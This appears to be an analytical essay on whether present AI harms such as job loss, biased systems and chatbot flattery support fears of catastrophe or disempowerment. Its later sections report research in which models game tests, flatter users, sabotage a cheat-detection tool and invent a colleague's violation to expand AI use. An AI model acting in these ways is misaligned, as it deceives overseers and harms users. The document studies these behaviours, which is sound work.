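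A shared opponent is an even weaker reason to link two harms. An artists' union and a safety group fighting the same company may find it useful to cooperate. But it would be a mistake to argue that "the company that stole our pictures is building superintelligence, so superintelligence will destroy us". Taking the pictures may have been wrong, but that doesn't make a superintelligent system any harder to control. The argument resembles guilt by association, in which people reject a claim because of the speaker's associates.

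An opponent's conduct can sometimes be evidence. If the company lied about the safety tests on its chatbot, people have a reason to distrust what it says about more powerful models. A speaker who makes this argument is claiming an evidence link, and has to explain why a company that was careful with its dangerous systems would have been unlikely to tell that lie.

### Multiplying the steps, and when not to

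Causal links to catastrophe usually have several steps, and a chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that three steps that are each 80 per cent likely have only about a 50 per cent chance of all happening.

Here is a longer chain, again with invented numbers. AI tools write code with security holes. Power companies install the code. Attackers find the holes. The attackers black out a continent for months. Civilisation never recovers. Suppose that each step is 70 per cent likely if all the earlier ones have happened, which is far too generous to the last two. The chance of the whole chain is

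0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about 17 per cent. A listener who finds each step plausible may come away thinking that the end is probable, when on these figures it is five times as likely not to happen. Even the 17 per cent is not what the AI tools add to the danger, since attackers might have found holes in code that people wrote.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain can also mislead, because the resulting 17 per cent is the chance of only one route, and there may be others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) finds no universal sequence that leads from capable AI to an existential disaster, and notes that avoiding such a disaster means avoiding all its possible forms. If there were three independent routes, each with a 16.8 per cent chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − (1 − 0.168)³, or about 42 per cent. Refuting one chain therefore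 defeats an argument that relies on it, but doesn't show that the fear is unfounded.

Steps can also be correlated, meaning that whatever makes one likely makes the others likely. The calculation above is correct only if each 70 per cent assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people often estimate each step separately. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that governments will be careless about AI, which would make each of five steps 95 per cent likely, and a one-third chance that they will be careful, which would make each 20 per cent likely. Each step then has a 70 per cent chance overall, but all five happen together about 52 per cent of the time, because carelessness makes every step likely. Correlation between whole routes has the opposite effect. If all three routes depend on careless governments, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one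 succeeds will be lower than 42 per cent.

A sceptic can also make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Twenty steps at 90 per cent each multiply to about 12 per cent, but many of those steps may be close to certain once the first few have happened.

### Good and bad slippery slopes

A slippery-slope argument warns against a first step because it would lead to further steps that end in disaster. Textbooks often list it as a fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* initially defines a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it really is. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, maintains that some slippery-slope arguments are not fallacies.

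Walton's example is a father who advises his daughter never to try heroin. He can explain that pleasure would drive her from one dose to the next at first, and withdrawal symptoms would later. She could stop after the first few doses, but at some point, which nobody can predict, she would lose the power to stop, and after that she would be ruined. From this example, Walton identifies the parts of a complete argument: a first step, further steps with "drivers" that push people along them, a grey zone in which people lose control at an unpredictable point, and a catastrophe at the end.

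In public debate, most of these parts are usually missing. When British legislators voted in 2015 to allow babies with genetic material from three people, opponents called it the first step on the road to designer babies. Walton judges that this argument failed as it stood, because it named a first step and an outcome but gave no reason to expect the steps between. "If we let AI mark homework, it will end up running the country" has the same fault, though there may be a respectable argument for it that the speaker has not given.

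A fuller argument might concern a benefits office that uses an AI system to draft its decisions, with staff checking every draft. The drafts are usually right and checking them is dull, so the staff check less carefully. The office saves money by not replacing people who leave, and new employees never learn to decide a case from scratch. After some years nobody there can overrule the system with any confidence, although no one could say on which day that became true. A researcher could visit real offices and look for each of these drivers. (The argument ends with one office losing control of its decisions. Someone who wanted to reach a permanent loss of human control would have to supply many more steps.)

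The natural reply is to propose a clear line, such as a rule that staff decide one case in ten without seeing a draft. Walton considers whether such a line can be drawn one of the most important questions to ask about any slippery slope. But the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) argues in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that a line helps only if other people will draw it in the same place. A future manager with a smaller budget might drop the rule.

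Volokh counts as a slippery slope any case where one decision materially raises the chance that others will later make a second decision that the person judging the first one opposes. He wants people to name the mechanism. He lists six ways registering guns could lead to confiscating them, including changed attitudes, political momentum and a shrinking number of gun owners. He finds only two of them fairly plausible, and both depend on the register itself. It would tell the authorities which houses to search, and it might give them legal grounds for searching. Someone who warns that one use of AI will lead to another should be able to name a similarly specific mechanism.

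A slippery-slope argument is good when the speaker can name the steps and what drives people from each to the next, explain why stopping becomes harder, and show that no dividing line is likely to hold. *Living on a Slippery Slope* accepts that some of these arguments are cogent, but recommends keeping even those out of moral and political debate, because people mainly use them to defend the status quo by making others afraid of change. People on both sides of the argument about AI do abuse them. For example, an opponent of regulation can claim that licensing the most powerful models will end in the government deciding what people may say. Volokh himself concedes that creating a police department is a first step towards a police state, and that we have to take it anyway.

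But avoiding these arguments altogether seems too strict, since some decisions are hard to reverse. Walton (1992) suggested using them more modestly, to shift the burden of proof. A well-made argument about the benefits office entitles the public to ask managers how they would go back to deciding cases by hand, even though it doesn't prove that the office will lose control.

### Changed meanings, vivid cases and differences of scale

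*Equivocation* means using a word in two different senses as though they were the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stock example, an argument that death must be happiness because both are "the end of life", though death is life's finish and happiness is its purpose. The AI version is harder to notice: "Chatbots give biased answers, so they are misaligned, and misaligned AI could kill us all."

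Jha and colleagues distinguish three things researchers mean by an aligned system. It may reliably do the tasks people give it, avoid making bad social trends worse, or not pursue undesirable effects in the world. The third sense is the one that matters to people who fear a takeover. The chatbot in the sentence fails in the second sense, while the warning about death concerns the third. Großmann objects to calling a system misaligned just because the outcome was bad. Suppose that in 2000 an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, exactly as its users wished. If transformers later caused a disaster, a definition based on outcomes would make that obedient system misaligned in retrospect. Harm can therefore come by accident from an aligned system, and the absence of harm doesn't show that a system is aligned.

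People can make the same mistake with "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that people use the word both for all harms from AI and for catastrophes alone. "The company's own tests found its chatbot unsafe for teenagers, and scientists warn that unsafe AI could end civilisation" uses "unsafe" in both senses. "Harm" also has both meanings in "AI already harms millions of people, so the harm that scientists warned us about is here." Writers can avoid this by replacing the word with a full description each time. It is then easier to see when no argument connects two statements, as in "The chatbot gives biased answers, and a system that deceives its makers and seizes power could kill us all."

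A vivid case can mislead even when no term changes its meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who rejects the Surgeon General's statistics because his Uncle Harry smoked for forty years and won a ski race. Someone who says "A chatbot threatened to ruin a man's life, so that is what these systems are really like" makes the same mistake. One case shows that a chatbot can produce a threat, but to learn how typical threats are, we would need to know how many conversations contained none. Rare faults can still matter a great deal because, as Großmann notes, they add up when systems operate on a very large scale. But anyone who makes that argument is assuming the faults are rare, and shouldn't also suggest that the case is typical.

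A harm can grow much larger and still be one that humanity recovers from. Multiplying the jobs lost to AI by a thousand would give us a terrible depression, and countries have recovered from depressions. Some speakers overlook this when they say that "AI has taken thousands of jobs, and extinction is the same problem on a bigger scale." *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires anyone who predicts an existential disaster to explain how humanity's options would become permanently unavailable. It calculates the existential risk from catastrophes as the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the probability that it becomes existential. With invented figures of 10 per cent and 5 per cent, the risk would be 0.5 per cent. Evidence that AI does a lot of damage bears mostly on the first probability.

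A gradual process can end in catastrophe even if nobody can point to the moment when it becomes one, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any single hair making him bald.

### Questions to put to a proposed link

- Is the claim that the present harm helps to cause the catastrophe, has the same cause, or is evidence for it? Or do the two only have a remedy or an opponent in common?
- Do the important words mean the same thing in both halves of the argument?
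- If somebody stopped the present harm tomorrow, would the catastrophe become less likely, and why?
- How likely would the present harm be if the fear of catastrophe were mistaken?
- What are the steps in between, how likely is each one given those before it, and what other routes are there?
- What would prevent people from stopping or turning back halfway?
- At what point does the damage become permanent?
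- What finding would persuade the speaker to give up the link?

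## From job loss to human disempowerment

Read as a causal claim, the slogan "AI is taking our jobs, and soon it will take our future" rests on the argument that AI systems will do more and more of the work, wages and bargaining power will fall, and governments and companies will depend less on ordinary people and eventually stop answering to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument.

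Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and states serve human interests fairly well, and ask what keeps them doing so. Part of the answer is that people steer institutions on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other part is that institutions need people to run them. A tax office can't easily do what all its clerks would refuse to do, and a government that depends on income tax has a reason to build schools whoever wins the election. They think we underrate this second kind of control because we have never seen a society without it.

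If AI takes over most labour and thinking, both kinds weaken. A bookkeeper whose employer can replace her for less than her rent can't win better terms by threatening to leave. She also has less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what she wants, and the government collects less tax from her and more from whoever owns the machines. These losses reinforce one another, since companies that grow richer can buy influence over laws, and those laws can make them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people permanently unable to command resources or affect decisions at all.

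Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, argued in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. He cites the researcher Allan Dafoe's account that Prussia began educating its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets were beating knights and needed soldiers with some schooling. The elites disliked the idea but had to compete. Duvenaud reasons that if competition gave ordinary people power, it could also take it away. He also mentions the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital during the pandemic and honked for weeks against a vaccine rule. Truckers will not be able to protest this way once lorries drive themselves.

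This account explains democracy mainly through economics, and rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. Duvenaud's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain would be unlikely to cancel its elections as soon as its workers became unnecessary. Duvenaud agreed, and said he expected support for democracy to decline slowly.

### Why no AI has to scheme

Competition could be enough to cause gradual disempowerment, even without misalignment. If machines become better than people at surgery, a hospital that still lets humans operate would seem reckless. Duvenaud compares it to letting a child do the surgery on bring-your-child-to-work day. Each hospital that switches to machines is protecting its patients. A company that keeps human managers will also be slower than its rivals, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind its neighbours.

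An obvious reply is that obedient, highly intelligent AI advisers would warn us. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he has two doubts. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate to prevent it, as happened before the First World War. And a government may not let its citizens use an AI that is very good at organising anti-government protests.

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI might help people stage coups, agrees that most people could lose power in this way. But in his rough notes on the paper, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he can't see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose it too. They would have truthful advisers, a strong wish to stay in charge, and few enough rivals to strike a deal with. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI does what it is told is ten times less likely than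 either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Davidson's objection shows that "our future" is ambiguous. If a small group used machines to rule everyone else, nearly all of us would be disempowered, but humans would still control the future. Davidson thinks job loss is a better reason to fear that outcome than to fear that humanity as a whole will lose control. Duvenaud might not find the distinction very comforting, since he says he would be really scared of a human dictator who didn't need citizens. But someone who warns that "humanity" will lose control is claiming too much if her argument shows only that a few people could rule the rest.

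### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare the future they fear with *rentier states*, countries whose governments live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Because that income depends little on citizens' work, these governments gain little from educating them. The "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive in a world where AI does the work. Drago and Laine expect it to be stronger than the oil version, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and because oil runs out, which gives its rulers a reason to develop other industries.

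The record of oil states is mixed. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had just over $8,000 per person a year in resource income, and an autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Over the same period, Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, and most of its people stayed extremely poor. Norway did better than either and has saved over $300,000 of oil money per citizen.

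A government that doesn't need taxes from its people may still look after them. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and other countries that were fairly democratic beforehand also tended to avoid the political damage. This is somewhat reassuring for rich democracies, which would have similar advantages when facing AI. Drago and Laine respond that few countries are governed as well as Norway. They also think that fear of revolt pushed the Gulf monarchies to build welfare states, and that a ruler with automated surveillance and drones would have much less reason to fear one.

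Oil states also show that having a job is different from being needed. Duvenaud describes the many relatives of Saudi princes who hold make-work posts and have very little political freedom, because anyone who causes trouble can lose the post. A law requiring companies to keep staff after machines took over their work would protect their wages, which might be reason enough to pass it. But striking would no longer give them power, because nobody would notice if they stopped working.

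### Ownership, tax and votes

People who lose their wages might still live on what they own. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all the income they generate goes to the humans who own them. If the systems did somehow earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and distribute the revenue. Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He thinks humans who owned a vast machine economy without understanding it would be in a similarly weak position, though he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how they would lose their share.

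Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's 2025 forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, uses the same aristocrats to make the opposite point. They lost relative power as the economy grew, and people don't generally think that was bad. The example fits both arguments because it leaves out the most important fact here, which is that an aristocrat who had lost his influence still lived in a country that needed people. He could get a job if his rents stopped.

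Ownership is also very uneven. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* cites UK research in which the highest-income groups held the most wealth and got the smallest share of their income from wages. Ownership would therefore protect the people who need wages least. A cleaner with no shares would depend on the government to tax the owners and pay her, and the government would do that only while it was still accountable to people like her. This is why Kulveit and colleagues don't regard redistribution as a separate safeguard.

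That leaves votes, which the law doesn't tie to work. Pensioners are the best counterexample to the simple argument that people lose political power when they stop working. Most of them no longer work, and governments still pay them a great deal of money. One explanation from economists is that retired people can put all their political effort into pensions, whereas workers divide theirs between the concerns of their age group and those of their occupation. But pensioners vote in countries that still need somebody's work, and younger voters expect to be old one day. We can therefore infer little from pensioners' success about a country where hardly anyone of any age is needed for work.

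Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find that competition prevents it. He also thinks politics would turn nasty if everyone lived on a state income, since each group could get more only by arguing that another deserved less. With so many people free to campaign all day, governments would be tempted to restrict protest. Wiblin pointed out that this seemed to make the same citizens both powerless and too powerful to tolerate. Duvenaud agreed and said that governments would crack down because the activists were so effective.

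That makes this part of the argument less gradual than its name suggests. People can see a crackdown, and courts and voters can oppose it while they still have some power. Davidson suggests leaving most of the work until later, because a slow process would let people study the problem as it developed, with AI to help them. But by then the people with most reason to object would have less bargaining power, so it seems unwise to put off easy safeguards, such as firm legal protection for protest.

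*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies a shared assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That isn't a safe assumption, because mass unemployment might bring in a government that halts development, or cause a slump that leaves companies unable to pay for it.

### How many people have to become unnecessary

Supporters of the argument disagree about how much work AI would have to take over before people lost power. In an earlier version of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago expected the process to begin once AI was better, cheaper, faster and more reliable than humans at "most economic activity", and the outcome to be fixed within one to five years of that point. Duvenaud thinks a state could not tolerate today's freedom to protest if 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing to do. But he says he wouldn't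 be very scared of a government run by machines if humans were still indispensable in some important roles.

Whether most people keep their bargaining power depends largely on who remains indispensable. If only one worker in a hundred were still needed, to maintain the data centres, those workers could demand almost anything, but they might demand it only for themselves. Most people could therefore lose their bargaining power long before machines replaced everybody.

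Many economists would object that people will always find work. By the principle of comparative advantage, it can still be worth having humans do whatever they are least bad at, even if machines are better at everything. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh the gain. He points out that we don't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. The principle also doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone could live on, or that an employer would mind losing the worker.

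### The labour market in late 2026

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. The total is about 0.12 per cent of the American labour force of roughly 170 million. The monthly average is about 5,000 layoffs, or one worker in 34,000.

The count includes a job only if a company announced the cut and named AI as the reason, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. As of June, Goldman's own model estimated a net drag of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI has affected. Even a full year at that rate would come to less than 0.1 per cent of the labour force. Meanwhile, construction jobs linked to data centres were an estimated 319,000 above trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, but they make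 it hard to argue that AI has so far reduced the total demand for human labour by much.

The effects are larger for people starting out. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). In February, Sanders gave the Senate a Stanford figure of 16 per cent. Displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, and those aged 35 and over are hit hardest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). This is some evidence for the argument's second step, because an employee who expects a long search has less bargaining power. In August, though, Goldman's researchers still described the effects as "limited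 to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). A Goldman memo in late October added finance, telecoms and administrative services to the affected industries.

Drago and Laine predicted that companies would first stop hiring beginners and then lay off more senior people in waves. The evidence on young workers fits the first half of this prediction. But someone who sees AI as an ordinary labour-saving technology would also expect companies to hire fewer beginners, since that is easier than sacking people. So the finding is good evidence that AI is replacing some workers, but weak evidence that people will one day be unnecessary.

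### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The figure of 208,000 depends on what companies say about themselves. A chief executive who has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI is making the company more efficient. Another might keep quiet about AI to avoid a row with a union. Faisal notes that Goldman hasn't shown how it counts.

The monthly figures are a reason to be suspicious when employers blame job cuts on AI. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In October they blamed it for 1,265, a fall of 97 per cent, though AI had not become that much less useful. Large companies make cuts in batches, which may explain some of the difference, but such a large swing probably also reflects which explanation was in fashion. By October, employers were citing market and economic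 conditions more often than AI as their reason for the year's cuts.

Companies can also cut jobs because of AI without using AI to do the work. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". A company that sacks 500 people to pay for data centres can truthfully say that it did so because of AI. Those people have still lost their jobs, but their case doesn't support the first step of the argument, because it doesn't show that a machine can do their work.

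Wilkins gives a weaker reason for doubt when he says there is little evidence that AI makes workplaces more productive. He cites an analysis in which people who used AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who didn't. But people who work longer may also get more done, and busy people may be more likely to start using AI.

None of this shows what share of the 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI had other causes. The true number of jobs AI has replaced could be lower for that reason, or higher because the count leaves out cases where a company used AI instead of hiring someone.

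### Whether past layoffs are a good guide

Someone who fears disempowerment can reasonably reply that all these figures describe the systems of the past three years, and that AI is improving fast. Suppose a claims handler's job consists of ten tasks and a machine learns to do nine of them. Her employer still needs her for the tenth, and may even value her more, because she can now settle many more claims. When the machine learns the tenth task too, she loses her job, but layoff figures would have looked reassuring until shortly before then.

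The business cycle can also hide automation's effect on jobs. *AI could displace one in 11 workers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman considers the wave delayed and expects another year of little hiring or firing. It also mentions sceptics who think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If they are right, many employees could already be less necessary than the figures suggest.

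So the small number of layoffs shouldn't reassure us much about the 2030s. But if past layoffs are a poor guide, people who make this reply can't also cite them as proof that disempowerment has begun. The case for worrying has to rest on what AI will be able to do and how institutions will respond.

Even the job losses Goldman forecasts are far too small for the argument's third and fourth steps, which require AI to do most work so well that displaced people have nowhere else to go. Displacing one worker in 11 would affect over 15 million Americans, about 74 times as many as in the count so far, and they would suffer badly. But many of them would find other jobs, and the other ten in every 11 workers would still be working, paying taxes and able to strike.

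Government revenue would be better to watch than layoffs. Drago and Laine suggest comparing rich countries' sources of revenue with those of oil states. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies rose towards those levels while income tax shrank, governments would be losing one of their reasons to care whether people had work. We could also watch whether strikes still win concessions, and whether people who lose their jobs in the next recession find others at similar pay.

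### An honest version and a misleading one

A speaker could honestly explain the link this way: "AI has replaced some workers, though not many so far. If it learns to do nearly all our work, governments and employers will need most of us less, and I'm afraid they will listen to us less. That may never happen, but I want our rights secured while they still need us."

A misleading version would be: "AI has already taken 208,000 American jobs. At this rate, humans will soon have no say in their own future."

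The second speaker's number comes from a real count, but by saying "taken" she treats the companies' explanations as established fact. "At this rate" is worse, because at the rate of the past 42 months it would take about 2,860 years to lay off the whole American labour force, even if nobody ever found another job. She actually fears that the rate will rise, but she gives her audience no reason to think it will. She also goes from some Americans losing their jobs to all human beings losing their say in the future without saying how one leads to the other.

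The first speaker separates what has happened from what she expects. She says "most of us", which allows that a few people might keep their power. She also explains why losing work might mean losing influence, so a listener who thinks pensioners disprove her explanation can object.

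## From biased and badly trained systems to misalignment

People who connect present AI harms to fears about misalignment usually argue that the two have the same cause. They say that today's systems treat patients unfairly, flatter their users or cheat on tests because developers trained them towards slightly the wrong thing, and that the same mistake could make a far more capable system dangerous.

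Developers make this mistake because they can rarely measure what they want. They want healthy patients or honest answers, but they have to train the system on something they can count, which we call a *stand-in goal*. Suppose a school wants educated children and starts paying its teachers according to exam marks. At first the best teachers earn the most, since good teaching raises marks. Then some teachers find that drilling old exam papers raises marks faster, and one finds that changing the children's answers after the exam raises them the most. The payments have made marks, which used to be a fair measure of education, less reliable.

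Training an AI system is like paying teachers by their students' marks, except that the system tries far more ways of raising the score than any teacher would. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces the problem to compression. Developers have to reduce everything people value to a single number or a pass-fail check, and whatever they leave out does not affect training.

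Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) makes the best-known case for treating all this as one subject. Its introduction tells three stories: software that picked up sexist associations from ordinary English, a program that scored criminal defendants, and an AI system that played a boat-racing game by driving in circles. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the system kept hitting the same few targets and never finished the race. AI ethics researchers study the first two stories, and AI safety researchers like to tell the third. Christian thinks both groups are trying to close the gap between what people mean and what they manage to specify. If he is right, someone who repairs unfair software is already working on a small version of the problem that people fear could lead to extinction.

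### Cost in place of need

American health systems use software to choose which patients should get extra help with complicated illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used program that affected millions of patients. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

The program's makers used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for illness. This was reasonable to try, because sick people usually cost more and health systems already keep the bills. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the program underestimated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. *AI health literacy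 as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer's team later developed a fairer version, and that their evidence came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

The case is strong evidence that competent people can choose a sensible-looking stand-in for what they want and fail to notice when the two diverge. It is very weak evidence that AI will escape human control, because the program only sorted patients by predicted cost. A version that predicted costs perfectly would still have been unfair to Black patients, but it would have been no more likely to escape control.

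### Approval in place of benefit

Companies train chatbots partly on human feedback. Raters choose which of two replies they prefer, or users click a thumbs-up, and the company trains the model to produce more of what people liked. This treats approval as a measure of benefit. People usually like answers that help them, but most of us also like to hear that we are right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how a model that developers push too hard towards helpfulness can give answers that please people over answers that are true.

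In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people excessively. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Outsiders rarely learn so exactly which proxy for good behavior went wrong.

Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who consulted a flattering model about a quarrel became more certain they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trained its next model on those ratings would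 be rewarding flattery that makes users less willing to settle their quarrels.

Some users have suffered much greater harm. *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the mathematics was real, and it kept reassuring him that it was. That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

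It is hard to say how much of this harm comes from training on approval. A chatbot might also feed a delusion because it learned from human writing to continue a story in the spirit in which it began. Or a company might know about the danger and launch the chatbot anyway. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving AI and children, separates technical failures from bad incentives, misuse and poor governance. It records which harms and failures occur together but does not claim that one caused the other.

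OpenAI's flattering model is better evidence about misalignment than the hospital program is. Nobody at OpenAI asked for flattery, but training produced a model that flattered people about their business plans and their medical decisions. It had also learned a way to influence people, which the hospital program never did. However, the flattering model did nothing to stop OpenAI from withdrawing it, and the company could see the fault as soon as users began posting screenshots.

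### A passed test in place of finished work

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way that the designers didn't intend, as the boat did. It is now a routine problem for companies that train models to write software. They give the model a faulty program and some tests, and reward it when the repaired program passes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report, describes agents that passed by finding and copying a repair someone else had published. Having noticed a tendency to cheat in early experiments, the developers built a separate agent to hunt for loopholes, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until it could find no more. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on another system, describes 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during a single training run. Some of the tasks had leaked the answer, and others were impossible because part of the problem was missing.

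Models also cheat after training. The benchmark ImpossibleBench uses tests that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is a case of cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cites cheating rates as high as 76 per cent among leading models on the benchmark's more realistic tasks. In its own experiments, *Countdown-Code* found that smaller models learned to cheat when only 1 per cent of the examples in an early stage of training showed cheating, and that later training by reward made the cheating worse.

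This is strong evidence that training can give a system an aim its makers don't share. They wanted working software, but the system learned to get a passing result. The problem also seems to get worse as systems become more capable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that reward hacks have become more complicated as its models have improved.

A sceptic could say, with some truth, that these are just badly made tests and that 305 fixes show engineers doing their job. But the MiMo developers stopped when their own agent produced no new ideas, and a more capable model might have produced others.

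### Whether a small fault spreads

A model that copies a repair hurts hardly anyone. It would be much more worrying if learning to cheat at one task made a model behave worse in general. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned on unrelated questions. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recall in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that it told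 people to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security. The code was just as insecure in that version, so the misalignment seems to have come from what the answers implied about the one giving them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect at OpenAI with bad advice about health, law and several other subjects. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Inside GPT-4o, the researchers found a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment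 with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns in four other models to web pages about villains and domination. A model that learns to give bad advice may in effect be learning to play a bad character it has read about.

These experiments don't support the shared-cause link by themselves. The researchers deliberately trained the models on bad answers, so the training target didn't differ from what they wanted. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic's Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025, provides the missing evidence. The team chose programming tasks with loopholes from the company's real training and told the model about possible hacks beforehand, through invented documents or its instructions. Training then rewarded the model for passing the tasks. Once it had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests unrelated to cheating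 at programming. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for catching cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

In the same study, ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a company that tested only conversations would have missed the problem. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread to other bad behavior, though the model kept cheating. This fits the idea that the model had been drawing a conclusion about its own character from its cheating.

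Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave an open model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and its misalignment rose as it began to cheat. Telling the model that cheating was fine prevented the spread here too. But when they tried to teach it this beforehand, using about 56,000 invented documents, it said it approved of reward hacking and then became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents.

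In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute got models to cheat consistently, but the models misbehaved more widely only occasionally. In one test, a model could invent a violation by a human colleague so that its employer would expand the use of AI. The worst model did so in 71 per cent of trials, but its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was 14.8 per cent. In the same set of runs, the largest model became less misaligned than before.

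Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that reward hacking led to almost no wider misalignment. They trained two large models on many kinds of cheatable task without telling them about the hacks first. One model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but both scored about zero on five of Anthropic's six tests of wider misalignment. The exception was a test that one model had sometimes failed even before this training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a character. A reader commented that several earlier attempts to produce wider misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published experiments make the effect look more common than it is.

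The measurements are also unreliable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on which AI model judged them and where the threshold was set. They also trained a small model on harmless but peculiar material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and about 5 per cent of its answers counted as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues tried to measure misalignment better by comparing each model with its original version and with a copy trained on good answers to the same questions. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), their eight models scored between 0.001 and 0.565. Bigger models were not reliably better or worse.

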